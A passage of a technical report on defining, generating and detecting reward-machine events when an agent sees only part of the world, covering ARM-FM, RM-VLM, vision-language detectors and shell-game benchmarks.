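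The drawback is that the agent now earns its reward by finding out whether the event has occurred. Suppose an episode starts with the lid shut and a 0.9 chance that the mug is inside, and the robot has no other mug to put in. The robot can stop at once, or take an effort penalty of 0.05 to raise the lid, look and shut it again.

| Reward of 1 for | Stop at once | Look first |
|---|---|---|
| mug in the shut box | 0.90 | 0.85 |
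| mug known to be in the shut box | 0 | 0.85 |

The look is worthwhile if a person will rely on the robot's report, but it is wasted effort if the person only wants the mug in the box. The knowledge reward also favours results that are easy to verify over better results that are harder to verify. If the mug survives with probability 0.95 in a padded opaque box and 0.8 in a glass box, a robot rewarded for a mug known to be intact chooses the glass box.

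The position of "known" in the sentence also matters. Suppose the mug slips into the box and chips with probability 0.2, and tipping the mug over carries no penalty of its own. With a penalty of 1 for "known to have been dropped", tipping the mug lowers the robot's expected reward by 0.2, so the robot shuts the lid without looking. With a reward of 1 for "known never to have been dropped", tipping the mug earns 0.8 on average and shutting the lid at once earns nothing, so the robot looks first.

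The robot can also lose knowledge it once had. In an example where a robot must work out its own position, Sakçak and colleagues distinguish coming to know it for good from knowing it again and again. If a person can take the mug out through the flap, the robot stops knowing that the mug is inside soon after the lid shuts. It can earn a reward for knowing at some step with a single glance, but a reward for knowing again and again would make it keep opening the lid.

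### A language that separates hidden facts from visible ones

A sensor that is occasionally wrong may never give the robot knowledge in this strict sense. Gürtler and Kaminski use probabilities instead in pBLIMP, a small programming language for controllers that act on incomplete information. To enforce its ban on ordinary tests of hidden facts, the grammar divides variables into observable and unobservable ones, and an observable proposition may contain only observable variables. Three special statements deal with the hidden part of the world:

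- **sample** gives an unobservable variable a random value, which models what the world does out of sight;
- **observe** copies the value of an unobservable variable into an observable one and updates the program's belief;
- **infer** chooses between two branches according to the probability that an unobservable proposition is true.

With "infer", the program can act on a hidden event without reading it from the current observation. For example, it could keep weighing the shut box until the probability that the mug is inside exceeds 0.95. Suppose this probability starts at 0.9, and each reading of the scale is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If the first reading is "heavy", the probability rises to 0.97 and the program stops. If it is "light", the probability falls to 0.69 and the program weighs the box again.

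The program stops once heavy readings outnumber light ones by one. If the mug is inside, it eventually stops with probability 1. If the mug is not inside, it stops with probability 0.25 and otherwise keeps weighing forever. Overall, it stops correctly with probability 0.9, stops wrongly with probability 0.025 and never stops with probability 0.075. When it does stop, the mug is missing in 0.025/0.925, or about 2.7%, of cases.

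Gürtler and Kaminski developed a calculus for proving such statements about every possible sequence of observations, even when the program has loops with no fixed limit. In their medical example, they use it to prove that the chance of discharging a patient who is still sick never exceeds the threshold the programmer chose.

The proof depends on where the program samples the errors. If a fault makes the scale wrong in the same way throughout the episode, the programmer should sample the error once, before the loop. After a first "light" reading, the probability then stays at 0.69 however often the program weighs the box, so the program never stops, even if the mug is inside.

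## How language models propose task events

In most of the work described so far, a person chose the events and wrote or trained the detector. Language models can now do both jobs. ARM-FM (Creus Castanver et al., released October 2025, published at ICLR 2026) is a useful example because its prompts are public. It takes a written task description and a picture of the environment, and produces a reward machine, a detector for the machine's events and a short written instruction for each of the machine's states.

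### ARM-FM's four prompts

Two of the prompts are for writing and two are for reviewing. For a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, the process is as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the grid world, the task and the agent's actions, and writes a reward machine. Each event must be a true-or-false condition on the environment's state, not an action, and its name must work as the name of a Python function.
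2. A second model, the critic, reviews the machine and either approves it or lists the changes it needs. The first model then revises the machine. The two repeat this for several rounds, and a person can replace the critic in any round.
3. A model writes one Python function for each event. The function's only input is the simulator object, and it may use only the attributes listed in the prompt. These are the contents of any cell, the agent's position and direction, the object it is carrying and the size of the grid.
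4. Another critic reviews the functions.

Creus Castanver and colleagues used GPT-4o for all of this writing, except in a test on 1,000 grid-world tasks, where open models did it.

These rules limit which events a model can propose. The permitted attributes describe only the present, so the machine has to keep track of the past. Hidden events are still possible, because a function can look up any cell of the grid, including those the agent cannot see.

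### What the critics check

Suppose a designer uses the same prompts for the mug task. The simulator stores whether the mug is cracked, and the designer adds that attribute to the permitted list. The model proposes the event "mug cracked" with a penalty. The event passes every check, even though the robot's camera and gripper cannot detect the crack.

| Check | Reviewed by | Why "mug cracked" passes |
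|---|---|---|
| as few states and transitions as possible | machine critic | it needs only one extra transition |
| events are conditions on the state, not actions | machine critic | a crack is part of the state |
| the machine covers every relevant change, including unusual cases | machine critic | a crack is one of those cases |
| progress earns rewards, setbacks bring penalties, and the agent cannot exploit their sizes | machine critic | a crack is a setback |
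| the order of the machine states fits the task | machine critic | the crack leads to a failure state |
| each event has exactly one function, with the same name | function critic | the model writes `mug_cracked` |
| the function is true exactly when the event is | function critic | it returns the simulator's own record |
| the function uses only permitted attributes | function critic | the attribute is on the list |

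Both critics also check the format. If the first model had left out the crack, the check for unusual cases might even have led the critic to request it. None of the four prompts describes what the agent can see, and none of the checks covers whether the agent's own sensors could reveal an event.

Telling the model that the agent sees only part of the world would take only a few lines. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) includes a prompt for another grid world that states that the agent has a 3×3 field of view, that its observations are partial views of a persistent world, and that the true states are hidden. The model in that system must explain recorded observations rather than propose events for a reward.

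### What the simulator stores and what the agent sees

The simulator stores every permitted attribute at every step, so it can always compute a function that uses only these attributes. This restriction rules out events that nobody could evaluate, such as "the agent understands the layout". It is also enough for calculating rewards in a simulator, where the detector may know more than the agent.

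However, the guarantee covers only what the simulator can compute. In the key-and-door task, the function for the event "door open" works like this:

```
for each cell in the grid:
    if the cell contains an open door, return true
return false
```

In a 16×16 grid, the function searches all 256 cells, but how many the agent sees depends on the settings. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes the library's grid worlds as partially observable, with an agent image that can cover either a limited distance or the whole grid. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* shows that the default image covers 7×7 cells, which would let the agent see at most 49 of the 256. Creus Castanver and colleagues do not specify which view their agents received.

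With the default view, "door open" is hidden whenever the agent faces away from the door. The observation history still determines whether the door is open, because the door starts locked and only the agent can open it. The machine also records the event by moving to its next state.

Even the view of the whole grid omits the contents of the agent's own cell, replacing them with a marker for the agent and its direction. Another ARM-FM task, in which the agent searches rooms off a corridor for a key, has an event for standing in a purple doorway without a key. The current image does not show the colour of the door under the agent, so if door colours change between episodes, the agent has to remember it.

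The events in the published grid-world functions are mostly about what the agent is carrying, where it is and which doors it has opened. An agent can usually work these out from its own history, so the lack of a visibility check did little harm here. But in a task where a second agent could open a door out of view, the same function would still pass the checks, even though the first agent's observations would no longer determine whether the event had happened.

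### Human corrections

Creus Castanver and colleagues list what people had to change in each environment.

| Environment | Human correction |
|---|---|
| fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | none; a person confirmed the machine after three rounds |
| unlock a door and pick up an object | add a transition for dropping the key |
| move a ball out of the way, then unlock a door | none |
| find a key in rooms off a corridor | add rewards for partial progress, such as entering new rooms |
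| mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world | none |
| 1,000 varied grid-world tasks | none |
| robot-arm tasks | rescale the rewards, because the arm grasped the object but did not move it to its target |

Without a transition for losing the key, the machine stays in the "has the key" state after the agent puts the key down. Its record of the past is then wrong, even if every label is correct. The agent still receives the instruction for the next stage and gets no reward for picking the key up again. After a person pointed out the missing case, the model added a transition back to the earlier state, triggered by the event lost_y_key.

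The critic's prompt already covered missing cases and penalties for lost progress, so including a check in the prompt does not ensure that the model finds the error. The result also varied between similar tasks, since the machine for the first task in the table included, without human help, a transition for losing the key.

None of the corrections concerned what the agent could observe. Training in the simulator would be unlikely to reveal a problem of that kind, because the functions can read the hidden facts there. The problem would appear only when someone moved the policy to a robot without those functions.

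### Training results and errors in the published machines

In three of the harder grid-world tasks, agents with a generated machine earned almost the maximum reward, while an ordinary learner, a learner with a bonus for exploring and a language model that chose actions directly made no progress. In the Minecraft-like world, the agent with a machine learned to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. In most of the robot-arm tasks, agents with a machine succeeded more often than agents rewarded only for finishing. All these results are averages over three training runs.

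The comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from dividing the task into stages and how much came from access to the simulator. The detector can search the whole grid, and the policy receives an encoding of the current machine state's instruction, but the other reinforcement learning agents had neither.

Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged under two conditions. No loop in the machine may have a positive total reward, and the reward for finishing must exceed anything the agent could earn without finishing. They report that all their machines meet the first condition, but the published robot-arm machine does not:

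- approaching the object earns 0.2;
- grasping it earns 0.4;
- losing the grasp costs 0.4 and returns the machine to its first state.

Each loop therefore earns 0.2 before discounting, and eight loops earn 1.6, more than the machine's reward of 1.5 for success. The higher success rates suggest that looping for reward did not dominate training. A person had rescaled these rewards, so the language model may not have caused the error. The total reward of a loop is simple to calculate, so a program could check every loop more reliably than a critic reading the machine.

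The published machine for mining a diamond also contains an error. Its reward list assigns the rewards for stone, iron and the diamond to transitions that do not exist, so the machine as written gives a reward only for wood. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the program used in training probably differed from the published version.

### A language model as the judge

Creus Castanver and colleagues tested generation on a larger scale by giving 1,000 grid-world tasks to open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Each model had to write the machine, the functions and the instructions, and another language model judged whether they were correct. Larger models did much better. One Mistral model was better at writing valid machines than correct functions.

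The judge and one of the strongest generators, Qwen3-32B, both came from the Qwen family. Models from one family may make similar mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a human check or a test in the simulator.

A correct function may also describe an event the agent cannot see. One goal in these tasks is for two objects to be on neighbouring tiles, which can happen anywhere in the grid. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues count such events only when they happen within the agent's view. A judge that compares the function with the task description has no basis for choosing this narrower definition.

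### Events for a detector that reads images

RM-VLM, from Parac, Ardon and colleagues, separates the choice of events from the simulator. A language model first reads all the task descriptions for an environment and proposes one shared set of events, each with a short symbol and a description. It then writes the reward machines for each task. When parts of a task are independent, such as opening a drawer and opening a window, it writes a small machine for each part, and a program combines them.

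The prompt for choosing events requires them to correspond to conditions that the tasks mention directly and to distinguish the same objects and properties as the tasks do. The model may not include preconditions, counts or two events that are opposites. It also receives a description of the scene, including how the objects look in the images. This gives it some information about what a camera can show, but no rule requires it to propose events that the camera can detect.

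The rule of favouring events that the task mentions directly could lead the model to propose an event that the current observation does not show. For the task "do not crack the mug", the rule favours "mug cracked" over "water under the mug", which the task does not mention but which could be visible to a camera.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested the generation step on twelve tasks in three environments, with ten runs per task. They used Gemma-4-31B, an open model, and compared its output with events and machines written by experts.

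| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| generated events can express all the expert events the tasks need | every run |
| generated events appear in at least one generated machine | 172 of 173 |
| machines built from generated events match the expert machines | 114 of 120 |
| machines built from expert events match the expert machines | 120 of 120 |

The generated events did not have to match the expert ones. In one grid world, the experts used five events, for three colours and two shapes, while the model proposed six, one for each coloured object. The model translated its events into formulas over the expert events. For example, "on the red circle" became "on a red object and on a circle".

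Two machines matched if the same shortest sequences of labels, up to length 15, led to success in both. For the one task that repeats forever, the comparison covered a single cycle. The six failed machines broke the formal rules, for instance by allowing two different transitions for the same label.

The model did much better when it could write separate machines for independent parts of a task. When it had to write a single machine for the whole task, it matched the expert machine in only 87 of 120 runs, even when given the expert events. It failed every time on the three robot tasks whose parts could be done in more than one order.

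### Agreement with experts and detectability

These tests measure whether the model chooses events that express the same tasks as the expert events, but not whether a detector could recognise the chosen events. If an expert and a model both chose "mug cracked" and wrote equivalent machines, the model would score perfectly, even though no image from the overhead camera shows the crack. The 172 events that appear in machines are relevant to the tasks, but they may not all be detectable from the current observation.

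The later experiments do not fill this gap, because Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained all their policies with the expert events and machines. The vision-language model also labelled images only for the expert events. The success rates therefore show what an agent can do with well-chosen events, which a model could often reproduce in separate tests.

Experts also supplied knowledge that made some events easier to detect. In the robot scene, the arm can put a cube in a drawer. Shutting the drawer hides the cube, like the mug in the shut box, but the scene description includes the rule that the cube is in the drawer whenever it is not visible, so a detector can infer the event from a single image. The rule is correct only because the drawer is the one place where the cube can be out of view.

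Another prompt does ask for the type of each event, lasting or momentary. It also asks whether the event is true when the machine reaches each state and whether a single action could then change it. The model's answers give the starting probabilities for tracking the machine state when labels are uncertain. They matched the expert version in 119 of 120 runs, although the model had a human-written description of the physical rules, such as that an open drawer stays open until something shuts it. The same prompt could also include a similar question about what the camera shows.

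### Other ways to divide the work

Some systems use a language model to write a complete reward function instead of named events. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier examples. Text2Reward writes Python reward functions and uses human feedback, while Eureka improves such functions through an evolutionary search. The paper's own method first divides the task into short subtasks, because a single function for a long task tends to become complicated. Reward code can also depend on hidden facts, and these may be harder to identify without named events.

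Other systems are more explicit about the input each detector uses. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), which builds models for robot planning, divides events into those computed from a list of objects and their properties and those judged from images. A designer can then see which input a detector needs, but not whether that input contains enough information. ExoPredicator similarly requires each new predicate to come with a way to evaluate it.

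People can also choose the events and leave only the detectors to be learned. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) start with a fixed list of events and train a detector on recorded episodes labelled with the true events. They note that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages use handmade detectors that read the simulator. Their approach avoids this but still requires true labels for the recorded episodes.

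### Signals that do not exist

A model may also write a detector for a signal that the environment does not provide. If a Python function reads a missing attribute directly, the program stops with an error when it first reaches that line, so the mistake is easy to find. ARM-FM's list of permitted attributes makes such mistakes less likely, and its function critic checks for them.

Some code hides the error. Several of the published ARM-FM functions use Python's `getattr` with a default value, which `getattr` returns if the attribute is missing. Those functions work because the attributes they read exist. But a function for a cracked mug written as `getattr(mug, "cracked", False)` would return false at every step in a simulator that does not record cracks. The reward machine would never apply the penalty, and nothing would indicate a fault. A function for the opposite event, "mug intact",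 would always return true.

When a signal is missing, the model can also guess it from one that is available. One published machine uses the event "entered the goal room". The permitted attributes shown for ARM-FM do not include rooms, and the function instead tests whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns of the grid. A code comment describes this as an example check. The function is correct if the goal room occupies those columns. Otherwise, it runs without an error but reports the wrong event.

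This guess also affects the reward. Entering those columns in the last stage earns 0.3 and moves the machine to a state with no further rewards. An agent that does this before picking up the ball cannot earn the machine's reward of 1 for the ball, but it still receives the environment's reward for finishing the task.

These examples show how such errors can arise but do not establish how often they occur. Creus Castanver and colleagues' judge scored the overall correctness of the generated code, so its scores do not give a separate rate for missing or substituted signals. The one unused event in the RM-VLM tests does not give a rate either, since an unnecessary event can still be easy to detect.

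A missing signal does not cause a program error when the detector is a vision-language model. RM-VLM's labelling prompt requires a 1 or a 0 for every frame, with no option for "cannot tell". If the event is "mug cracked" and the image shows only a shut box, the model must still output 1 or 0.

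## Vision-language models as detectors of hidden and past events

RM-VLM detects events with Gemma-4-31B, an open vision-language model. In tests by Parac and Ardon, this model labelled a hidden event almost perfectly, but mislabelled a visible one so often that always answering "false" would have scored higher. The prompt included a rule for inferring the hidden event, and that rule would fail in a slightly larger world.

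### Three worlds and the questions asked

The three test worlds differ in how much a single image shows:

- **GeoGrid** is an 8×8 grid viewed from above, with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. The five events describe what the agent is standing on: something red, green or blue, a circle, or a triangle.
- **OGBench-Scene** is a robot arm with a drawer, a sliding window, a lock button for each and a red cube. The events are "drawer unlocked", "window unlocked", "drawer open", "window fully open" and "cube in drawer".
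- **MiniWorld-Pickup** is a walled room that the agent sees in first person, with a box and a ball in each of three colours. An event is true only at the step when the agent picks up a matching object, which then vanishes from the room.

In the first two worlds, each query covers one event in one recorded episode. The prompt describes the scene, gives one example image where the event is true and one where it is false, and then shows the episode's frames in order. The model writes a short analysis of the visual evidence before giving a 1 or a 0 for each frame.

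Running such a large model at every step would take too much compute, so Parac and Ardon trained a small network to reproduce its labels. This network supplies the labels when the trained agent acts. For the grid and the robot scene, it takes a single reduced frame as input, whereas the large model can also use earlier and later frames. The small network would therefore be unable to detect an event that depends on the past, even if the large model had labelled it correctly.

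### The cube and the window

Some events in the robot scene are rare, so a detector that always gives the more common answer can still have high accuracy. The table compares the model with this baseline. The false-alarm rates, meaning how often the model reports an event that is not happening, are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Event | Frames where true | Accuracy | Accuracy of a constant answer | True cases found | False-alarm rate |
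|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 51.8% | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 54.5% | 96.2% | 1.9% |
| drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 68.1% | 90.1% | 33% |
| window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 63.9% | 40.3% | 30% |
| cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 83.0% | 98.4% | 0.5% |

The model reports "window fully open" in 40% of the frames where it is true and 30% of those where it is false, so the report is very weak evidence that the window is fully open. The event depends on how far a panel has slid, and a nearly open window counts as not open. The locks are easier because a locked handle is red. For the cube, the model only has to detect whether a solid red block is in the picture.

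The small network reached 99.2% on the cube from a single 64×64-pixel frame, so detecting this event does not require memory in this scene. It reached 81.7% on the open drawer, better than the labels it learned from, but only 58.3% on the window.

### A second hiding place

The scene description includes the rule that a cube not in view is in the drawer. This rule assumes a closed world, in which the list of possible places is complete and only the drawer can hide the cube. The robot arm is transparent in the images, which helps because a solid arm could also hide the cube from the camera. Under these conditions, the current image determines whether the cube is in the drawer, so "cube in drawer" counts as visible in the determination test even when the cube is out of sight.

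Suppose a designer gives the model the same rule for the mug: if the mug is not visible, it is in the box. The rule works if the mug can only be on the table or in the box. Now suppose there is also an opaque bin next to the box, and the recorded data contain these 100 frames.

| Where the mug is | Frames | Label from the rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| in view | 70 | not in box | not in box |
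| in the shut box | 24 | in box | in box |
| in the bin | 6 | in box | not in box |

The rule is wrong every time the mug is in the bin, although it looks like a good detector because it is right in 94 frames and finds every mug in the box. A more capable vision model would not help, because an image of the shut box and closed bin is the same whichever one holds the mug.

The error rate also depends on what the robot does. In these frames the false-alarm rate is 6/76, or about 8%. If a new policy put the mug in the bin as often as in the box, with 15 frames of each, the rate would be 15/85, or about 18%. An error rate measured on old recordings can therefore be wrong for the agent that later uses the detector.

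Other evidence may make one hiding place more likely. *What's in the Box?* (2025) asked people and models which of two boxes held an object, given the sizes of the boxes and the sounds the objects made. A yoga mat, for example, is unlikely to fit in the smaller box. A vision-language model's answers correlated only weakly with people's (0.31). Even if judged perfectly, such clues would often give only a probability. In the mug task, the earlier frames are better evidence because they show which container the robot lowered the mug into.

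### Finding the moment when an object vanished

MiniWorld-Pickup requires evidence from earlier frames, because an object missing from view may be behind the agent. Parac and Ardon therefore showed the model every frame of an episode and asked, separately for each of the six objects, at which frame it disappeared.

The prompt describes a pickup as an object being large and centred in one frame and gone in the next, although the camera has not moved. An object that is out of view because the agent turned or walked away does not count. Under the robot prompt, an absent cube counts as proof that it is in the drawer, which is right for that environment, but in this one absence alone proves nothing.

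The prompt also includes a rule to count a pickup if the agent walks right up to an object and the object does not appear in any later frame. This rule depends on later frames, so the model could not apply it while the agent is still acting. A program then moves each reported time to the nearest pickup action within four frames. Eight of the 5,000 episodes exceeded the model's input limit of 262,144 tokens, so Parac and Ardon left them out.

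On average, each event is true in about 1% of frames, so accuracy is not very informative. The large model found 97.0% of the true events, and 99.0% of its reports were correct. The small network trained on its labels found 98.8%, and 99.1% of its reports were correct. The small network uses the frames before and after a pickup action, which are enough because the object disappears between them. The whole episode was needed only when the large model produced the training labels.

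### A belief update with a prior over labels

RM-VLM keeps a belief over machine states, like the earlier methods, but also uses knowledge about which labels are possible in each state. Let σ be a true label and σ̂ the label the detector reports. For a move from machine state u to u′, the update computes the weight

C(u, u′, σ̂) = Σ P(σ | u) × P(σ̂ | σ),

where the sum runs over the true labels σ with δᵤ(u, σ) = u′. The new belief in u′ is proportional to Σ b(u) × C(u, u′, σ̂), summed over all u. P(σ̂ | σ) comes from each event's measured detection and false-alarm rates. P(σ | u), the prior, is the probability of each true label before the detector reports anything.

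A program builds the prior from the language model's answers about each lasting event. In a given machine state, the event gets probability 1 if it is true and cannot change, 1 − ε if it is true but can change, ε if it is false but can change, and 0 if it is false and cannot change. The value of ε is 0.005 in the robot scene.

Parac and Ardon illustrate the prior with the task "reach a red object" in GeoGrid. Every object has a colour and a shape, so "red" is never true without a shape also being true. Suppose the detector finds 90% of true events and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If it reports only "red", the belief that the agent has not yet reached a red object stays at 0.94. If it reports "red" and "circle" together, the belief that the agent has reached one rises to 0.84.

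This prior also assumes a closed world. If someone added a red square to the grid, a report of "red" without "circle" or "triangle" would be correct, but the update would treat it as a probable mistake.

The update can also recover from errors. Suppose a machine moves from "locked" to "unlocked" when the drawer is unlocked, and back when it is locked. With the measured rates for that event, one report of "unlocked" raises the belief in the "unlocked" state from 0 to 0.26. A second such report raises it to 0.96, while a report of "locked" instead lowers it to 0.01. Independent belief updating can move probability only along the machine's transitions, but this update also lowers the belief in any state that makes the report unlikely. It would not help with a mug drop that left no trace, because each label would then be equally likely whether or not the mug had been dropped.

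The prior can limit the effect of false reports of one event by requiring a more reliably detected event to happen first. The robot must unlock the drawer before opening it, so the machine includes a separate "unlocked" state. While the drawer is locked, a false report of "drawer open" cannot complete the task. But the update still treats reports at different steps as independent. If the model misreads the same unlocked, closed drawer in five frames in a row, the update multiplies the odds that the drawer is open by more than 150.

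### Task success

Parac and Ardon trained policies with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which learns from recorded data without new interaction with the environment. They compared RM-VLM with three methods that have no reward machine. One imitates the recorded behaviour, one uses the vision-language model to estimate progress on the whole task, and one uses it to identify when the whole task was complete. The table shows the best of these three for each task. "Naive" uses a reward machine but treats every label as correct.

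| World and task | Best without a machine | Naive | RM-VLM | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: three triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: the same, repeated | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: six objects, ordered by colour | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GeoGrid: three colours, avoiding triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Robot: open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
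| Robot: close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Robot: cube in drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Robot: cube in drawer, window open | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MiniWorld: three boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MiniWorld: six objects, ordered by colour | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniWorld: three balls, avoiding boxes | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| MiniWorld: ball, box, ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

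The values are success rates averaged over five training runs, except for the repeated task, where they are the number of completed cycles relative to the number achieved with true labels. Each run's score comes from its best checkpoint, chosen through trial episodes in the simulator. A designer who could not measure success independently would need another way to choose a checkpoint.

RM-VLM beat the methods without a machine on every task. In MiniWorld, replacing the detector's labels with true labels improved success by at most 0.02, so the remaining failures came from learning to act, not from the detector. In a separate GeoGrid test where the agent learned by acting, RM-VLM matched methods whose detectors had learned from true labels.

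The robot results do not closely follow label accuracy. RM-VLM performed as well as true labels did on both tasks that require an open window, although the labels for "window fully open" were the least accurate. The belief update probably helped, because Naive did much worse on both tasks. But Naive also used smaller machines without the extra "unlocked" states, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the update from that of the larger machines.

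When Parac and Ardon flipped 2% of GeoGrid's labels, Naive's success on the six-object task fell to 0.55. Independent belief updating scored 0, and RM-VLM's update scored 0.79. But RM-VLM's update needs reasonable estimates of the labels' error rates. With 5% of labels wrong, success was 0.52 when the update assumed the correct rate and 0.54 when it assumed half that rate. When it assumed twice the correct rate, the belief became so vague that the agent learned nothing.

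### How much of the Close+Lock failure comes from the labels

True labels made a large difference only on Close+Lock, Parac and Ardon's task of closing and locking both the drawer and the window, where they raised success from 0.53 to 0.97. With the model's labels, the standard deviation across runs was 0.18. On this evidence alone, poor labels seem to explain the failure.

Results with a second learning algorithm, Flow Q-Learning (FQL), complicate that explanation. FQL suits continuous actions like a robot arm's, and its success rate on Close+Lock was 0.92 with the same labels and rewards. The labels therefore contained enough information to solve the task in most episodes. Label errors still contributed to the failure under IQL, which succeeded once the labels were correct. The most plausible interpretation is that FQL tolerates these particular errors better. Parac and Ardon do not report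 FQL with true labels, so how much the errors reduced its success rate is unknown.

FQL was not better than IQL overall. Its success rate was 0.61 on putting the cube in the drawer, compared with 0.87 for IQL, and 0.47 when the window also had to be open, compared with 0.73. The model's labels had not lowered IQL's success rate on either task. A low success rate can therefore come from the learning algorithm even when the detector is good enough, so a designer should change only one of them at a time to find the cause.

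The robot labels could also miss brief events, which these tasks hardly test. The model received only every tenth frame, and a program filled in the labels between them. This works for states that normally last many frames, such as a drawer being unlocked or a cube being in a drawer. But if a mug fell for three frames, a sampled frame would show the fall only 30% of the time, and the program could not recover it otherwise. To detect a momentary event, the model needs every frame or a lasting trace, such as a mug on the floor.

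### Learning detectors from labelled episodes

Ground-Compose-Reinforce (Li et al., 2025) learns event detectors from labelled episodes instead of using a large vision-language model, and uses them to run any reward machine built from the same events. In GeoGrid, the episodes came from an agent that moved at random. In DrawerWorld, a simulated robot scene with two drawers and three boxes, people controlled the robot and had it touch at most one box per episode. A handmade detector supplied the true labels in both worlds, although Li and colleagues suggest that human annotators could do this.

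The learned detectors worked on new combinations of events. The robot learned to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in order, although no recorded episode included more than one of them. In another task, it had to lift the green box, first opening a drawer if the box was shut inside. It succeeded 61% of the time, while every comparison method scored 0.

DrawerWorld's events include which box is in which drawer. The learned detector takes one state at a time as input, and the method assumes that this state contains everything relevant. This assumption holds if the input includes the position of a box in a closed drawer. If the input were a camera image that showed only two closed drawers, training on more labelled episodes would not enable the detector to identify which one held the box.

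### Shell games and hidden objects

Earlier frames reveal which container holds an object, but if someone then moves the containers, the detector must track them. The shell game tests this by hiding a ball under one of several identical cups and swapping them. Liu and Lee (March 2026) found in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* that every model they tested scored near chance after five swaps. With no swaps, most were nearly perfect, so they could remember which cup hid the ball when the cups stayed still. Accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap.

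This weakness did not show in some older scores. Liu and Lee examined real cup-game videos from the Perception Test benchmark and found that some had transparent or distinctive cups that gave the answer away. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the full set but 31% on three-cup games without such clues, where chance is 33%.

Newer models do much better. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) and *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu et al., 2026) tested them in October and November. The longest games use the format of *MET-Bench* (2025), in which each image shows one swap.

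| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Real cup games | Cups, 16 swaps | Shells, 50 swaps | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 28% | 36% | – | – | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 96% | 68% | – | – | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1 | 100% | 100% | 93% | – | – | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 96% | 100% | – | 34% | 40% | Ye and colleagues |
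| GPT-6 Sol, thinking | 84% | 92% | – | 78% | 97% | Ye and colleagues |

RM-VLM uses Gemma 4 31B as its detector, so the first row matters most for it. Gemma labelled the cube in a fixed drawer almost perfectly, but it would probably fail if a person swapped two identical boxes, one of which held the mug. Thinking before answering also makes a large difference. GPT-6 Sol scored 30% on the five-swap cup game when it answered directly.

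A weaker model can do better if it is asked about the right moment. Yang and colleagues use separate software to track every cup and ask the model which numbered cup the ball was under just after someone hid it. The tracker then supplies the final position. With this method, Gemma 4 31B solved every synthetic game, and its score on the real ones rose to 49%. When a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was given the same numbered cups but asked where the ball was at the end, its score on the synthetic cup game fell from 100% to 28%. The question about vanishing objects in MiniWorld uses the same idea. For the mug, a detector could report "mug put in left box" when it happens, and the machine could store that event, or a tracker could if the boxes move.

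Outside tools do not always help. The same method lowered GPT-6.1's score on real cup games from 93% to 71%, mostly because of tracking errors.

Ye and colleagues instead changed the model. They argue that each swap must update the result of the previous one, and that a model with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of updates before it answers. In a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, the ball's position became readable about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps no layers were left. They then let each attention layer reuse its earlier output as the video progressed. The modified model reached 91% on cup games with 16 swaps and 99% on shell games with 50 swaps, without writing out any reasoning.

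On general video questions, the modified model scored 5.8 points higher than the ordinary fine-tuned one when the question was about deceptive actions, but 7.7 points lower when it was about the order of events. It kept the latest state but lost details of earlier moments. Such a model may therefore be better suited to detecting that a mug is in a shut box, which is a fact about the present, than that the mug was dropped before the lid was shut.

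Everyday videos are difficult even for models that solve short shell games. *TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,323 questions about objects that disappear, return or change in real videos. People answered 89.3% correctly. On the 1,845 questions that Yang and colleagues used for testing, GPT-6.1 scored 52.5% and Gemma 4 31B scored 40.0%, while guessing gives about 30%.

Models that predict video have a related problem. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a ball in a box and examined V-JEPA 2, which predicts internal representations of the missing parts of a video. The model's encoder, which reads the video, still held the information that the ball was in the box 3.5 seconds later. Its predictor included the ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second. Training the predictor for 3,000 steps on artificial scenes with containers raised its score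 on the hidden ball from 0.05 to 1.00. The predictor had failed to use information that the model already held, unlike the case of the mug in one of two closed containers, where a single image does not contain the answer.

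## Testing a proposed event on data and repairing it

A designer without a trustworthy model of the world cannot rely on the two-copy test, but can test a proposed event on recorded episodes if a simulator or a person supplies the truth for some of them. Suppose a language model has proposed the event "mug cracked". The test has three steps:

1. Search for recordings with matching observations in which the event is true in one and false in the other.
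2. Train one classifier on the current observation and another on the observation history, and compare their errors.
3. Measure how often the detector reports the event when it is true and when it is false, then repeat the measurement on episodes from the trained policy.

Researchers already use versions of all three steps, mostly for other purposes. The combined procedure for reward machine events and the comparison of repairs at the end are this report's synthesis, not published practice.

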